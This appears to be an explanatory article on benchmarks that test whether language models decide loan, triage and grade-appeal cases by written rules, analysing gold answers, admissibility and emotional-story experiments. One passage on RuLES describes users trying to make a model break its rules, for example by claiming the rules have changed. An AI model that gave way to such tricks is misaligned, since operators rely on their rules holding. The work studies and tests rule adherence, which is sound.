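# Benchmarks that test whether language models decide cases by written rules

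## What a rule-based decision benchmark contains

A rule-based decision benchmark is a set of test cases that check whether a language model can decide cases by written rules. Each test case gives the model an institutional role, such as loan underwriter or triage nurse, along with the rules of that role, the facts of one case and a short list of permitted decisions. The model picks a decision, and a program compares it with the answer the benchmark's authors fixed in advance.

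In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) tested whether emotional stories sway a model that has rules to follow. In one case, a homeowner applies to refinance a mortgage. The homeowner has a credit score of 672, a verified income, and a debt-to-income ratio (the share of income that goes to debt payments) of 38.5%. The lender's rules set a credit score threshold of 680. The application also includes a vivid account of housing insecurity and personal danger, which the underwriter must disregard under the rules. The correct decision is DENY. Chun and Elkins found that emotional stories had almost no effect.

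### The parts of a scenario

A single test case of this kind is a *scenario*. The mortgage scenario begins with a role, "Loan Underwriter", and four rules:

- F1: the applicant's FICO score (a standard US credit score) must be above 680.
- F2: the debt-to-income ratio must be 40% or less.
- F3: the income the applicant reports must match the W-2, a US wage statement, to within 5%.
- F4: hardship narratives are inadmissible, and the decision must rest on the quantitative criteria alone.

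Chun and Elkins modelled these on the guidelines of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, and on the underwriting standards of the mortgage company Fannie Mae. The applicants are fictional. The paper gives F1 as "> 680" in the rule itself but as "≥ 680" in a summary table. A score of 672 fails both versions, but a score of exactly 680 passes only the second.

F1, F2 and F3 set conditions that the applicant must meet. F4 is an *admissibility rule*, a rule about which facts, sources or proofs may count towards the decision. The credit score, the debt ratio and the verified income are *admissible facts*, and the hardship story is not, whether or not it is true. In a real application, a hardship story might reveal something about the applicant's ability to repay, so Chun and Elkins wrote theirs to contain no facts relevant to the lending criteria.

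Admissibility rules also differ in strength. F4 excludes hardship stories completely. In the same study's scenario about a university officer who hears appeals over late work, a personal story without documents is inadmissible only "as sole basis for approval". That wording leaves open whether the story may add weight to other evidence.

The *decision space* is the closed list of decisions the model may return. For the underwriter, it is APPROVE or DENY. For a triage nurse in the same study, it is PRIORITIZE or WAIT, and one rule gives priority to any patient whose blood oxygen is below 92%. A closed list lets a program grade the answers, but it makes the task less realistic because the model cannot ask for a newer credit report or pass the file to a manager, as a human underwriter could. If the model tries to do so, or if its output is missing or garbled, the result is an *invalid response*,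 which a program cannot score as a decision.

The last part is the *gold answer*, the decision that the benchmark stores as correct for the scenario. It is never included in the model's input. For the mortgage case, the gold answer is DENY, which both authors checked independently.

The prompt presents these parts in a fixed order. It starts with the model's role and job, which the model must do "strictly according to the rubric below". The next part gives four instructions: consider only the admissible facts, ignore anything marked inadmissible, cite the rules that justify the decision, and return only JSON (a plain-text format of named fields that programs can read). The permitted decisions, the rules and a template for the reply come next, followed by the applicant's figures. The hardship story comes last, in a separate block labelled as not to be used.

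### The rules as a function

Chun and Elkins write a decision task as a triple (*X*, *Y*, *f\**). *X* is the set of possible case facts, *Y* is the decision space, and *f\** is a function from *X* to *Y* that the rules determine. For any set of facts *x*, *f\**(*x*) is the correct decision. For the underwriter, with credit score *s*, debt-to-income ratio *d* and income mismatch *m*, the function comes to this:

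*f\**(*s*, *d*, *m*) = APPROVE if *s* > 680, *d* ≤ 40% and *m* ≤ 5%; otherwise DENY.

The homeowner meets the debt and income requirements but not the score requirement, so the value is DENY. Strictly, the rules list only what an applicant must have. It is natural to also read them as approving anyone who meets every requirement, and the study relies on this reading elsewhere. For example, the gold answer is APPROVE for an applicant with a score of 695, a ratio of 32.1% and verified income.

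Besides *x*, a prompt contains a narrative *n*, here the hardship story. A model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, so its behaviour is a probability distribution over *Y*, written *M*(*x*, *n*). The narrative is not an input to *f\**, so if swapping one inadmissible story for another changes the model's distribution of decisions, something other than the rules is affecting the result.

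The mortgage case is a narrow instance of a general task that Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, describe as a policy, a question and a case. The reply may be an amount, a category, a conditional answer or a request for more information. In their account, a single stored decision is justified only when the policy and the case determine it. If the supplied rules and facts allow more than one decision, the case is *underdetermined*, and no function *f\** exists for it.

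### What the reply lets a grader check

The underwriter's reply has four fields. A correct reply to the mortgage case might look like this:

| Field | Content | What a grader can check |
|---|---|---|
| decision | DENY | Does it match the gold answer? |
| admissible_facts_used | Credit score of 672 | Is the fact in the file, and does a rule make it relevant? |
| inadmissible_facts_ignored | Hardship story | Did the model recognise the excluded text as excluded? |
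| rule_ids_cited | F1 | Does this rule lead to this decision on these facts? |

Only the first field is necessary, and some benchmarks ask for little else. The other three matter because a model can reach the right decision for the wrong reason. Suppose it denied the mortgage because of the 38.5% debt ratio, which F2 permits. The decision would match the gold answer, but the same mistake would lead the model to wrongly deny an applicant with a score of 720. *RGDT-BENCH* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two responses correctly reject an insurance-style claim. One rejects it because the claimant missed a deadline, although a valid waiver had excused the delay. The other notes the waiver and rejects the claim because the policy does not cover it. A grader who looks only at the decision gives both full marks.

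*Rule adherence* therefore means reaching the decision the rules require, on grounds the rules allow. The extra fields are imperfect evidence of this, because a model may list the story as ignored when the story did influence its decision. The standard for a complete answer is also somewhat loose. A reply that cites F4 alongside F1 is surely acceptable, since F4 is the reason for leaving the story out, but a grading program that accepts only one cited rule would mark it wrong.

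### How the task differs from its neighbours

Of the several kinds of test that resemble rule-based decision benchmarks, the closest are instruction-following tests, whose instructions concern the form of the answer. IFEval, a widely used example from 2023, has 541 prompts built on 25 types of instruction that a program can verify. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) points out that a word counter can check whether a model followed an instruction to write fewer than 400 words. *ComplexIF* (2026) reports that leading models now score near the maximum on IFEval. It offers a harder test of the same ability, on which the strongest of 14 models met every format constraint in fewer than half of the program-checked tasks.

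*RULEARENA* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes such instructions from rules, which constrain how the answer follows from the inputs. The mortgage prompt contains both, and a model can obey one and break the other. It can return valid JSON that wrongly says APPROVE, or deny the loan for the right reason in a paragraph that the grading program cannot parse. A program can check the word count without any information about the applicant, but grading the mortgage decision requires the credit score.

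Moral dilemmas are further from rule-based decisions because no given rule settles them. Researchers test language models on these too, and Chun and Elkins cite work from 2025 in which models were more biased towards inaction than people were. The underwriter, by contrast, does not have to judge whether 680 is a fair threshold, or whether someone in danger of losing a home deserves an exception. The benchmark excludes these reasonable questions about the lender's policy by design. Chun and Elkins accept that in some settings, such as asylum and end-of-life care, indifference to a person's story could be a fault.

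Deciding a case by written rules is easily confused with predicting what an official actually did. Suppose a sympathetic underwriter approved the homeowner's loan. The right answer in a prediction test would be APPROVE, because that is what happened, but in a rule-based test it would still be DENY. Gold-50, a prediction benchmark in *Augur* (2026), describes fifty real product and policy changes and asks how each turned out. Public reaction decided the outcome in 28 of them. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) asks both kinds of question. One prompt asks for the most likely outcome for two candidates for a job, home or school place. A paired prompt makes the model "the final decision-maker" and asks what the outcome should be.

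The second prompt is still not a rule-based decision, because it contains a role and a choice but no rule. A bank-complaint prompt in *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) comes closer. It has an assessor's role and three permitted outcomes, but it gives historical rates instead of deciding rules: 66% of complaints need no action, 31% a non-monetary correction and 3% a payment. Nobody could derive a gold answer from these rates, because how often assessors pay compensation doesn't determine when a particular customer is owed any.

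### Where the tests came from

The format comes from research on reading comprehension done before chatbots were in wide use. *Interpretation of Natural Language Rules in Conversational Machine Reading* (Saeidi, Bartolo and colleagues, 2018) introduced ShARC, in which a system reads a short rule and a person's situation, then answers yes or no or asks a follow-up question. *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2020) introduced SARA, which contains simplified parts of the US tax code, 276 yes-or-no cases and 100 cases about the amount of tax due. SARA also includes a hand-written program in the logic language Prolog that answers every case correctly, which amounts to writing out *f\** as code. *Conditional QA* (Sun, Cohen and Salakhutdinov, 2021) introduced the ConditionalQA dataset, which added answers that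 hold only under stated conditions. *LEGALBENCH* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) gathered 162 legal tasks, some of which involve applying a supplied rule to a set of facts to decide the outcome.

*Can LLMs Follow Simple Rules?* (Mu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced RuLES, a benchmark that came from computer security. Its rules govern the model's own conduct in a conversation, so there is no applicant or file to assess. The 14 scenarios contain 19 rules, of which nine forbid something (do not reveal the secret key) and ten require something (give a set reply when the user says a certain thing). RuLES tests whether the model follows the rules while a user chats about other things, asks it outright to break them, or tries a trick such as announcing that the rules have changed. A few lines of code search each response for a breach, so grading doesn't need people or a second model. This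 check is crude, because a model that prints the forbidden password "Open Sesame" in lower case passes.

In a later revision of the paper, Mu and colleagues reported that nearly all of the models they tested did poorly. GPT-4 came close to a perfect score but still failed 93 test cases, including 18 simple direct requests. Those models are long out of date, but the benchmark's design has lasted better, particularly its use of short programs to grade responses and of a user who tries to get the model to break the rules.

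RuleArena then used real rules, covering airline baggage fees, basketball trades and income tax, and many more benchmarks of this type appeared in 2026. *JevBench* (2026) has 240 synthetic cases in 12 areas, from content moderation to expense claims, with gold answers computed from the facts behind each case. *StreamDecisionBench* (2026) tests decisions that have to stay current as new records arrive. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) gives models earlier decisions alongside the written policy, and in four of its seven models, close decisions shifted towards the recorded outcomes. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) gives models legislation and an applicant's data and asks for a reply with two fields, one for whether the applicant is eligible and one for why. On the English-language requirement for British citizenship, every leading model it tested scored 100%, while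 the small GPT-5-nano scored 48.8%. The best models now apply simple rule sets reliably, and much of the newer work looks for what still causes errors, such as long chains of exceptions.

### Why institutions and researchers want them

Rule-based decisions determine what people pay and what they may have. Xiao and Cai mention charges, refunds, access to services and permission to act, and Zhao and colleagues add benefit applications and compliance checks. An institution that uses a model for some of these decisions needs to know how often the model departs from policy, and it may have to answer for the errors. Zhou and colleagues open their paper with the case of Air Canada, which had to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed. General test scores are a poor substitute for measuring how well a model follows rules, since Mu and colleagues found that success at obeying prohibitions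 had zero or negative correlation with standard academic benchmarks, at least among the open models of that period.

Researchers value these benchmarks mostly for the gold answer. It lets them compare different methods on the same cases, such as asking a model directly, having it translate the policy into code, or giving it tools. It also lets them change a single fact and know beforehand what the decision should be. If the homeowner's score rises from 672 to 700, for example, the decision should become APPROVE. The tests are also cheap. In their main experiment, Chun and Elkins collected 16,564 valid responses from eight models for $5.35.

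The gold answer is also the part of such a benchmark most vulnerable to error. Xiao and Cai audited nine public benchmarks and found gold answers that contradict the supplied rules, so a model could lose marks for applying a rule correctly.

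## When written rules fix a single correct answer

To defend DENY as the gold answer in the mortgage case, the authors of a benchmark must show that the rules and the facts leave no other decision open. A set of rules can guarantee this for every case only if it meets five conditions:

- Every case that could arise gets a decision.
- No case gets two different decisions.
- Where two rules conflict, the text settles which one prevails.
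- The boundaries are exact, so that a score of 680 clearly passes or clearly fails.
- There is a provision for missing facts.

For a single scenario, it is enough to show that the rules settle that case, even if they would leave others open.

### The loan rules as a decision table

Each of the three lending criteria is a yes-or-no question, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of applicant. A decision table lists them all. F4 has no column because it only limits what the underwriter may use to answer the questions.

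| Score above 680? | Debt ratio 40% or less? | Income within 5%? | Rules failed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | none | APPROVE |
| no | yes | yes | F1 | DENY |
| yes | no | yes | F2 | DENY |
| yes | yes | no | F3 | DENY |
| no | no | yes | F1, F2 | DENY |
| no | yes | no | F1, F3 | DENY |
| yes | no | no | F2, F3 | DENY |
| no | no | no | F1, F2, F3 | DENY |

The table makes two of the checks mechanical. The rules are complete if every row has a decision, and consistent if no row has two. The table also shows that drawing one scenario from each row would make a misleading benchmark, because a model that denied everyone would score 87.5%.

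The rows where exactly one test fails are the most useful for detecting skipped tests. A model that never checks the credit score wrongly approves the homeowner, who fails only F1. If the homeowner also had a debt ratio of 45%, the same model would deny the loan because of the debt, and its decision would match the gold answer. The mistake therefore appears in only one of the eight rows, the one where F1 alone fails. Likewise, skipping F2 or F3 produces a wrong decision only in the row where that test alone fails. The approval row and the three single-failure rows are therefore enough to catch any model that skips one or more tests or always denies. In a single-failure row, there is also only one failed rule to cite, and changing one fact is enough to reverse the decision.

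Chun and Elkins's three loan scenarios cover three of these four rows. The homeowner fails only the score requirement. A small business with a score of 710 and a debt ratio of 45.2% fails only the debt requirement, and the third applicant meets every requirement. All three files list the income as verified, so a model that ignored F3 would still get full marks.

Under the triage rules, by contrast, any one of three criteria is enough for PRIORITIZE: low blood oxygen, an abnormal heart rate, or a note that the patient is unresponsive or newly confused. Seven of the eight possible combinations of these criteria therefore lead to PRIORITIZE, and one leads to WAIT. A revealing test case is a patient who meets exactly one criterion, such as the one in the benchmark with a blood oxygen of 89% and a heart rate of 110.

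No triage rule expressly makes the remaining patients wait, just as no loan rule expressly approves anyone. Whether a rule excludes the cases it doesn't mention is an old question in law. In *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer asks how strongly we should presume that legislatures have excluded the situations they did not include. One rule he discusses avoids the problem by empowering a police officer to ticket "those and only those" driving faster than 55 miles per hour. A benchmark can do the same with a closing line such as "In all other cases, WAIT."

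The loan rules cannot conflict as long as each one only adds a requirement, but exceptions can create conflicts. Suppose the lender adds rule F5, under which anyone with ten years of on-time mortgage payments qualifies. For a homeowner with such a record and a score of 672, F1 leads to DENY and F5 to APPROVE. The lender has to state that F5 prevails over F1, and also whether it prevails over the debt and income rules. Lawyers have maxims for such conflicts, such as that a specific rule prevails over a general one, but a benchmark that relies on a maxim should include it in the written rules.

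### Boundaries and missing facts

F1 is published in two wordings, "above 680" and "at least 680", which give different decisions only for an applicant with a FICO score of exactly 680. Either wording alone would fix a single decision for that applicant.

The discrepancy matters for an extra scenario in which the applicant has a score of 680, a debt ratio of 39.8% and an income mismatch of 4.94%. Chun and Elkins describe the case both as borderline, with an uncertain answer, and as barely meeting every criterion. The eight models approved the applicant in every valid response. If the prompt required a score of at least 680, the answer was clear and the models were right, but if it required a score above 680, they were wrong every time.

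The income rule has a less obvious gap. Reported income must match the W-2 to within 5%, which could mean 5% of the W-2 figure or 5% of the reported figure. An applicant who reports $105,200 against a W-2 of $100,000 is off by 5.2% of the W-2 figure and 4.9% of the reported figure, and so fails under the first reading but passes under the second. The phrase "5% of the W-2 amount" would close the gap.

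If the file has no W-2, the decision for the homeowner with a score of 672 stays the same, because the application fails F1 regardless of the W-2. For an applicant with a score of 700 and a debt ratio of 35%, the decision depends on what the W-2 would have shown. In general, we can test whether a missing fact matters by filling it in every possible way and checking whether the decision changes. Let *C*(*x*) be the set of complete files consistent with the known facts *x*. The rules justify a gold answer only if *f\** has the same value for every file in *C*(*x*).

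If each test can come out as pass, fail or unknown, the decision table grows to 27 rows. The row where every test passes is still APPROVE. In 19 rows at least one test fails, so the answer is DENY. The other seven have no failures but at least one unknown, and the original rules give no answer for them. The lender can add a default rule, such as "treat any missing figure as a failure", which turns all seven into DENY, or add a third decision, REQUEST INFORMATION.

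The default rule keeps grading simple but is harsh on someone who forgot to attach a page. A third decision is closer to what an underwriter would do, but it needs a rule for when it applies. *GAIN* (Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami, 2026) lets models comply with a company norm, deviate from it, or escalate to a supervisor. It treats escalation as appropriate when the case exceeds the model's authority or when the information is insufficient. An option that broad would be hard to grade against gold answers, because escalation could be justified in almost any case. A narrower rule would be to request information only if the missing document could change the decision, so the homeowner without a W-2 would still get DENY.

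### Three kinds of admissibility rule

Even when a file is complete, admissibility rules determine which parts of it count. They do this in three ways, and each allows a different test.

| What the rule does | Example | What a test may assume |
|---|---|---|
| Excludes a topic | Hardship stories do not count towards a loan | Rewriting the story never changes the correct decision |
| Requires a type of proof | Income must match a W-2 | The same income can count with the document and not without it |
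| Bars a fact as the sole basis | A personal story alone cannot win an appeal over late work | Rewriting the story may matter if there is other evidence |

The exclusion of a topic amounts to an invariance. If *x* is the admissible part of the file and *e* and *e′* are any two versions of the excluded text, then

*f\**(*x*, *e*) = *f\**(*x*, *e′*).

A rule that a story cannot be the sole basis for approval gives a weaker guarantee. If nothing else in the file supports approval, swapping one story for another does not change the correct answer. If something else does support it, the story might change the decision, and unless the rules specify how much weight the story gets, they don't fix a single correct answer.

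A rule may not be the kind its wording suggests. In the triage scenarios, rule M4 works as a complete exclusion of descriptions of distress, although it reads like a sole-basis rule because it makes them inadmissible "without objective findings". Any one of those findings is enough for PRIORITIZE without the description, so the description can never change the outcome.

The invariance fails when the excluded text contains a fact that another rule makes relevant. Suppose the homeowner's hardship story mentions eleven years without a missed mortgage payment, which is evidence for an exception under the imagined rule F5. Deleting that sentence may change the correct decision. F4 excludes hardship stories but does not specify whether it excludes every fact in them. A proof requirement would help. If only the loan servicer's records count as proof for F5, the sentence alone cannot justify an approval,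 though it could still be a good reason to request those records if the decision space allows that.

Chun and Elkins ran into this problem when they added immigration cases. They left out rules with many waivers, or with presumptions that an applicant can rebut, wherever an emotional story could plausibly justify an exception. Even then, they found it harder to separate emotion from evidence.

### The published grade-appeal rules

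The grade-appeal scenarios in the same study are a good place to try these checks. A university officer decides appeals over late work under three rules:

- A1: an appeal submitted more than 24 hours after the deadline requires external verification ("medical note, dean's letter") dated within two business days of the missed deadline.
- A2: the appeal must include the completed assignment, or a timestamped draft that demonstrates substantial progress.
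- A3: a personal story of hardship, without documents that satisfy A1, is inadmissible as the sole basis for approval.

In one scenario, the student provides a system log showing that an upload failed at the deadline. The gold answer is APPROVE, with the explanation "technical failure documented", but none of the three rules mentions technical failure. Whether APPROVE follows from the rules depends on when the student appealed and whether the student attached the work, and the published description omits both facts.

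| | Assignment or adequate draft attached | Only the log attached |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal within 24 hours | APPROVE, with or without the log | DENY under A2 |
| Appeal after 24 hours | Depends on whether the log is external verification | DENY under A2 |

A log of a failed upload is neither an assignment nor a draft, so submitting the log alone leads to DENY. If the student attached the work and appealed within a day, the rules allow approval even without a reason, so the log makes no difference. After 24 hours, the decision depends on A1. The log has the right date, but it comes from a computer system, and A1 lists a medical note and a dean's letter. The answer is DENY if A1 accepts only those two documents, but a log might qualify if they are just examples.

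Elsewhere in the paper, Chun and Elkins give timestamped logs as an example of valid evidence, so their intention is clear enough, but the rules don't state it. That both authors independently arrived at APPROVE suggests that they shared an understanding of the policy, whereas a model has only the text. The models may have received a fuller file than the one-line published description. However, APPROVE does not follow from the published text, and the case is underdetermined at best. This may help explain why models did much worse on the evidence-changed controls for two of the grade-appeal cases than for the loan cases. Chun and Elkins also suspect that the rules were difficult to interpret. The case could be fixed by adding one more rule, such as "a system log of an upload that failed at the deadline counts as external verification", plus a submission time and an attached draft.

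Another scenario seems to have the right answer for a doubtful reason. A student offers a letter from a roommate claiming illness, and the gold answer is DENY because the letter is "insufficient per A1". But the version of A1 in the paper's sample prompt is shorter and lacks the words "medical note, dean's letter". A model given only the words "external verification" could reasonably accept a letter from someone other than the student, and Chun and Elkins also list "third-party verification" as valid evidence. If the student attached no coursework, DENY is still correct, because the appeal fails A2 however A1 is read. A grading program that required A1 as the reason would then penalise a model for citing A2, which is the better argument.

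### Words with uncertain edges

Better drafting can supply a missing rule about logs, but it cannot settle every case in advance. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly forbids a car, but it is unclear whether it forbids a bicycle, roller skates, a toy car or an aeroplane. Hart argued that a general word must have some standard instances if people are to communicate at all, and that around this core there is always a "penumbra" of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard ones and lack others. Philosophers call this feature of words *open texture*. Deduction cannot settle the debatable cases, because it shows only what follows once someone has decided that a toy car is a vehicle, and that decision has to rest on something else, such as the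 social aims of the rule.

Two borderline scenarios in the study by Chun and Elkins fall in the penumbra. In one, a student has finished 40% of an assignment, and A2 requires "substantial progress". In the other, a patient has intermittent confusion, and the triage rule requires "new confusion". Neither case can have a gold answer until someone defines these terms. The patient's blood oxygen of 92% and heart rate of 118 are also borderline, but they clearly don't meet the thresholds, which are below 92% and above 120. The models were divided on both cases, approving the student's appeal in 76.7% of responses and making the favourable decision for the patient in 74.3%.

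Benchmark authors can define the terms in their rules, for example by stipulating that substantial progress means at least half of the assignment. Hart criticised judges for doing something similar when they picked out a few features of the standard vehicle, such as being self-propelled and used on land, and applied them everywhere regardless of the consequences. Under a rule against vehicles in a park, such a judge would ban an electric toy car and admit a bicycle. That may be bad policy, but it is acceptable in a test of rule-following, which only measures whether the model applies the definition it received.

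Numerical rules also depend on someone having already classified the facts. Hart wrote that "fact situations do not await us neatly labeled, creased, and folded," but in a benchmark they are usually labeled in advance. The mortgage file, for example, lists one FICO score, 672. A real file might contain different scores from different credit bureaus, or two applicants with a score each, and F1 does not specify which score counts. Much of the gold answer's certainty comes from sorting that the benchmark's creators did before the model saw the case.

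### Rules that give bad results

Lon Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, a reply published alongside Hart's article, argued that we have to read rules in light of their purpose. His best-known example is a group of citizens who want to mount a military truck in the park as a war memorial. A truck is a standard example of a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the ban on vehicles was meant to cover this one. If purpose governs even the clear cases, a low credit score should lead to DENY only when it signals a risk of default, and no decision table could list the answers in advance.

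Schauer's account of rules explains why a benchmark may set a rule's purpose aside. A rule is a generalization that serves some purpose but fits it imperfectly. For example, a restaurant's "No dogs allowed" rule excludes a well-behaved guide dog but not a bear. People who treat the rule as a rule of thumb will correct such results case by case, while people who decide by the rule will follow it even where it defeats its purpose. For Schauer, this resistance to correction is what makes a generalization a rule. DeCew, reviewing Schauer's book, points out that on this view a rule is not defective just because it covers too much or too little.

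The threshold of 680 is a generalization about who will repay. The homeowner at 672 may be a safer borrower than many people at 700, and if so, denying the loan is a mistake about that borrower. DENY is still the gold answer because the prompt's instruction is to decide "strictly according to the rubric". If the instruction were to find reliable borrowers with the help of some guidelines, DENY would need a different justification. Schauer treats these ways of deciding as points on a continuum, so an intermediate instruction, such as "follow the policy but use good judgement", leaves the gold answer in doubt.

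The legal theorist Larry Alexander (1991) writes in *The Gap* that there may always be a gap between what we have reason to do, all things considered, and what we have reason to make our rules require. A gold answer in a rule-based benchmark records only what the rules require.

Many legal rules are less rigid than the loan criteria. According to Schauer, rules in the legal systems we know best have presumptive force, which means that they normally decide the case but a strong enough reason can override them. Such rules are *defeasible*, meaning that a further fact can overturn a conclusion that was sound without it. F1 becomes defeasible when the lender adds F5, but each case still has a single gold answer because F5 is an exception with a definite test, which only adds a column to the table. If the exception is instead for "compelling circumstances", nobody can list in advance everything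 that might qualify. Benchmark designers can then write gold answers only for extreme cases, where reasonable people could not disagree about whether a compelling circumstance exists.

### Hidden information and competing aims

Some researchers object that even carefully drafted rules don't fix a single correct answer in institutional work. Kawarada and colleagues assume that business norms are inherently imperfect. In their opening example, a customer accidentally damages a new product. The warranty excludes such damage, but an experienced employee exchanges the product to keep the customer's loyalty. Each of their 1,200 scenarios puts a norm in conflict with a business goal, and most add a pressure to break the norm, such as an old client's crisis or a personal bonus. They compare the models' choices with those of seven people per scenario.

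In *KWBench*, Maloo (2026) raises a different objection, comparing mathematics and coding to chess, where players can see the whole board, and professional work to poker, where some cards are hidden. A hiring manager does not know whether a candidate's competing offer is real. A buyer who gives a company 48 hours to accept an offer may be revealing that they think the company is underpriced. On this view, even a loan file is strategic, because the applicant knows more than the lender and has chosen what to include.

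Neither objection shows that written rules lack a single answer. The warranty norm clearly requires the employee to refuse the exchange, but whether the employee should obey it remains open, which is the gap Alexander describes. The 223 tasks in Maloo's benchmark have fixed criteria, and a response that misses any mandatory criterion scores zero, so a task can have an answer key even when motives are hidden. Unlike the mortgage prompt, which identifies the kind of problem, those tasks require the model to work it out for itself.

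Defenders of such benchmarks can still reply that many routine decisions are simple threshold checks. Hart gave a similar answer to the American legal realists, who in the 1930s stressed how little of a judge's work is pure logic. According to lecture notes from Pomona College, his answer was that most laws apply quite clearly, which is why people find them fairly easy to follow. This seems right for much of lending and triage, where the decision often depends on one number. But the share of clear cases surely varies between institutions, and a benchmark built from clear cases cannot establish what it is. If a decision is only a threshold check, a few lines of ordinary code are enough, with no risk that a sad story will affect the result. An institution needs a language model mainly when the facts arrive in letters, scans and statements that someone must first read and classify, and a benchmark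 that provides a list of admissible facts leaves out that step.

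## Experiments that change one part of a case

Chun and Elkins changed one part of each case at a time to test whether emotional stories affect a model's decisions. They concluded that the effect is practically zero. Their main experiment supports this conclusion for the nine cases they wrote, but several follow-up experiments are too imprecise to support it, and the published materials contain some important errors.

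### Three versions of each case

The nine scenarios cover lending, triage and grade appeals, with three in each area. Each scenario has an emotional version, which contains the inadmissible story, and two controls:

- The *neutral control* replaces the story with irrelevant text of similar length. For the mortgage case, this is a passage about something like a botanical garden.
- The *evidence-changed control* alters an admissible fact so that the correct decision changes. For the mortgage case, the credit score rises to 700.

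The neutral control accounts for prompt length, because a story makes the prompt longer and length alone might affect the decision. The evidence-changed control detects models that give the same decision whatever the facts. A model that always gives the unfavourable decision would look robust, because stories make no difference to it, and it would get six of the nine ordinary scenarios right, because their gold answers are DENY or WAIT. Its failure would show only when the score rises to 700 and it still denies the loan.

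The stories have three levels of emotional intensity and two styles, polished prose and clipped fragments. Each has three versions, for a total of 9 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 162 prompts. The eight models include small commercial ones, such as GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and open ones, such as Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Each model was to answer every emotional and neutral prompt 20 times at a temperature of 0.7, which lets replies vary between runs. Of the 17,280 planned replies, 16,564 were valid.

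### Decision drift and flip rate

*Decision drift* is the approval rate with the inadmissible text minus the approval rate with the neutral control. In the triage scenarios, PRIORITIZE counts as an approval. The *flip rate* is the share of matched pairs in which the two decisions differ. Each pair has one reply to the emotional version of a scenario and one to the neutral version of the same scenario.

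Suppose a model decides ten loan applications, once with a story and once with neutral text:

| | APPROVE with the story | DENY with the story |
|---|---|---|
| **APPROVE with neutral text** | 2 | 2 |
| **DENY with neutral text** | 2 | 4 |

The model approves four of the ten applications under either version, so the drift is 40% − 40% = 0. But four applicants got a different decision because of the text, or at least alongside it, so the flip rate is 40%. If *u* pairs change from DENY to APPROVE when the story replaces the neutral text, *d* pairs change the other way, and there are *n* pairs in all, then

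drift = (*u* − *d*) / *n*, and flip rate = (*u* + *d*) / *n*.

Drift can therefore be zero even when the text changes many decisions. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) reports a similar effect in a comparison of two compressed versions of the same model. Their scores on 1,000 maths problems were within 0.58 percentage points of each other, but switching versions changed 9.1% of the answers from right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right.

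The flip rate has the opposite weakness, since it also counts random variation. If a model approves a case with probability *p* whatever the text, two independent replies differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 50% when *p* is 0.5. To find out how many flips the story causes, we would need to pair neutral replies to the same scenario and subtract the rate at which they differ. Chun and Elkins do not report this baseline. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, measured similar noise by running their unaltered prompts twice. The models' choice rates moved by 1.1 to 2.5 points on average between identical runs, depending on the benchmark.

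### What the main experiment found

The overall drift was −0.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to +1.4. More intense stories did not have more effect. The drift was −0.1 points at the lowest intensity, +0.6 at the middle one and −0.6 at the highest. For seven of the eight models, the interval included zero. The exception was Mistral-7B, whose drift of −2.6 points would mean that stories made it slightly less generous.

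Decisions differed in 194 of 6,734 matched pairs, a flip rate of 2.9%. The story version received the more favourable decision in 88 of these pairs and the less favourable one in 106. By the formula above, the drift among matched pairs was (88 − 106) / 6,734, or about −0.3 points.

Chun and Elkins attribute the flips to random variation between runs. That may be right for most of them, but an additional experiment with six models at temperature 0 raises some doubt. At that setting, a model should give nearly the same reply to the same prompt every time, yet the flip rate was higher, at 6.3%. The drift was again −0.1 points. The experiment used a different set of models, and commercial systems are not perfectly repeatable even at temperature 0. Still, the text probably caused some of those flips, in opposite directions that happened to cancel out.

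On the evidence-changed controls, the models gave the correct decision in 82.2% of 1,946 replies. They were right 97% to 100% of the time in the lending and triage scenarios, so their low drift there was not due to rigidity. Nearly all the failures came from two grade-appeal scenarios. The paper reports figures of 44.1% and 55.3% for these without making clear whether they are pass rates or failure rates, but either way the models got only about half of the cases right. The grade-appeal rules are also the ones that leave some gold answers in doubt. One of the two scenarios had a drift of 0.0, but models that kept denying the appeal after the evidence changed would also have a drift of 0.0. The published results cover only six of the nine scenarios.

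### Taking away the prompt's safeguards

The main prompt has a warning label, an exclusion rule, a separate block for the story and a list of ignored facts, which make the story fairly easy to disregard. Chun and Elkins removed these features in a series of *ablations*, experiments that take out one component to see whether a result depends on it.

The first change was to drop the instruction to ignore the story and label it only as the applicant's statement. The drift was +1.0 points. Lending rule F4 still excluded hardship stories, so the change did not remove every instruction to ignore the story. It is unclear how many models took part. The main text reports all eight, but an appendix limits this experiment to three open models, on the grounds that leading providers restrict changes to the system prompt.

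A second ablation removed the exclusion rules themselves, such as F4, and also tried placing the story among the admissible facts. The homeowner's gold answer stays the same without F4, because a score of 672 still fails F1. The four combinations had these drifts, in percentage points:

| | Story in a separate block | Story among the facts |
|---|---|---|
| **Exclusion rules present** | −0.8 | +1.1 |
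| **Exclusion rules removed** | −0.3 | +2.4 |

On average, moving the story raised the drift by 2.3 points and removing the rules raised it by 0.9. All four intervals include zero, so these increases could be due to chance, but they are what we would expect if the safeguards slightly reduced the drift. The share of invalid responses also rose, from 5.5% with both safeguards to 12.4% with neither.

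The reply format seems to matter less. The drift was −0.9 points with the full format, −0.1 when the models were asked for only the decision and the rules, without the list of ignored facts, and −0.8 when they could answer in ordinary prose.

The models might also have memorised common thresholds such as 680. Three models therefore decided cases with unusual thresholds, including a credit score of 723 and a debt ratio of 37.5%. They decided every case correctly, with or without a story. This is good evidence that they can apply an unfamiliar threshold, although such simple comparisons give a story little chance to affect the decision.

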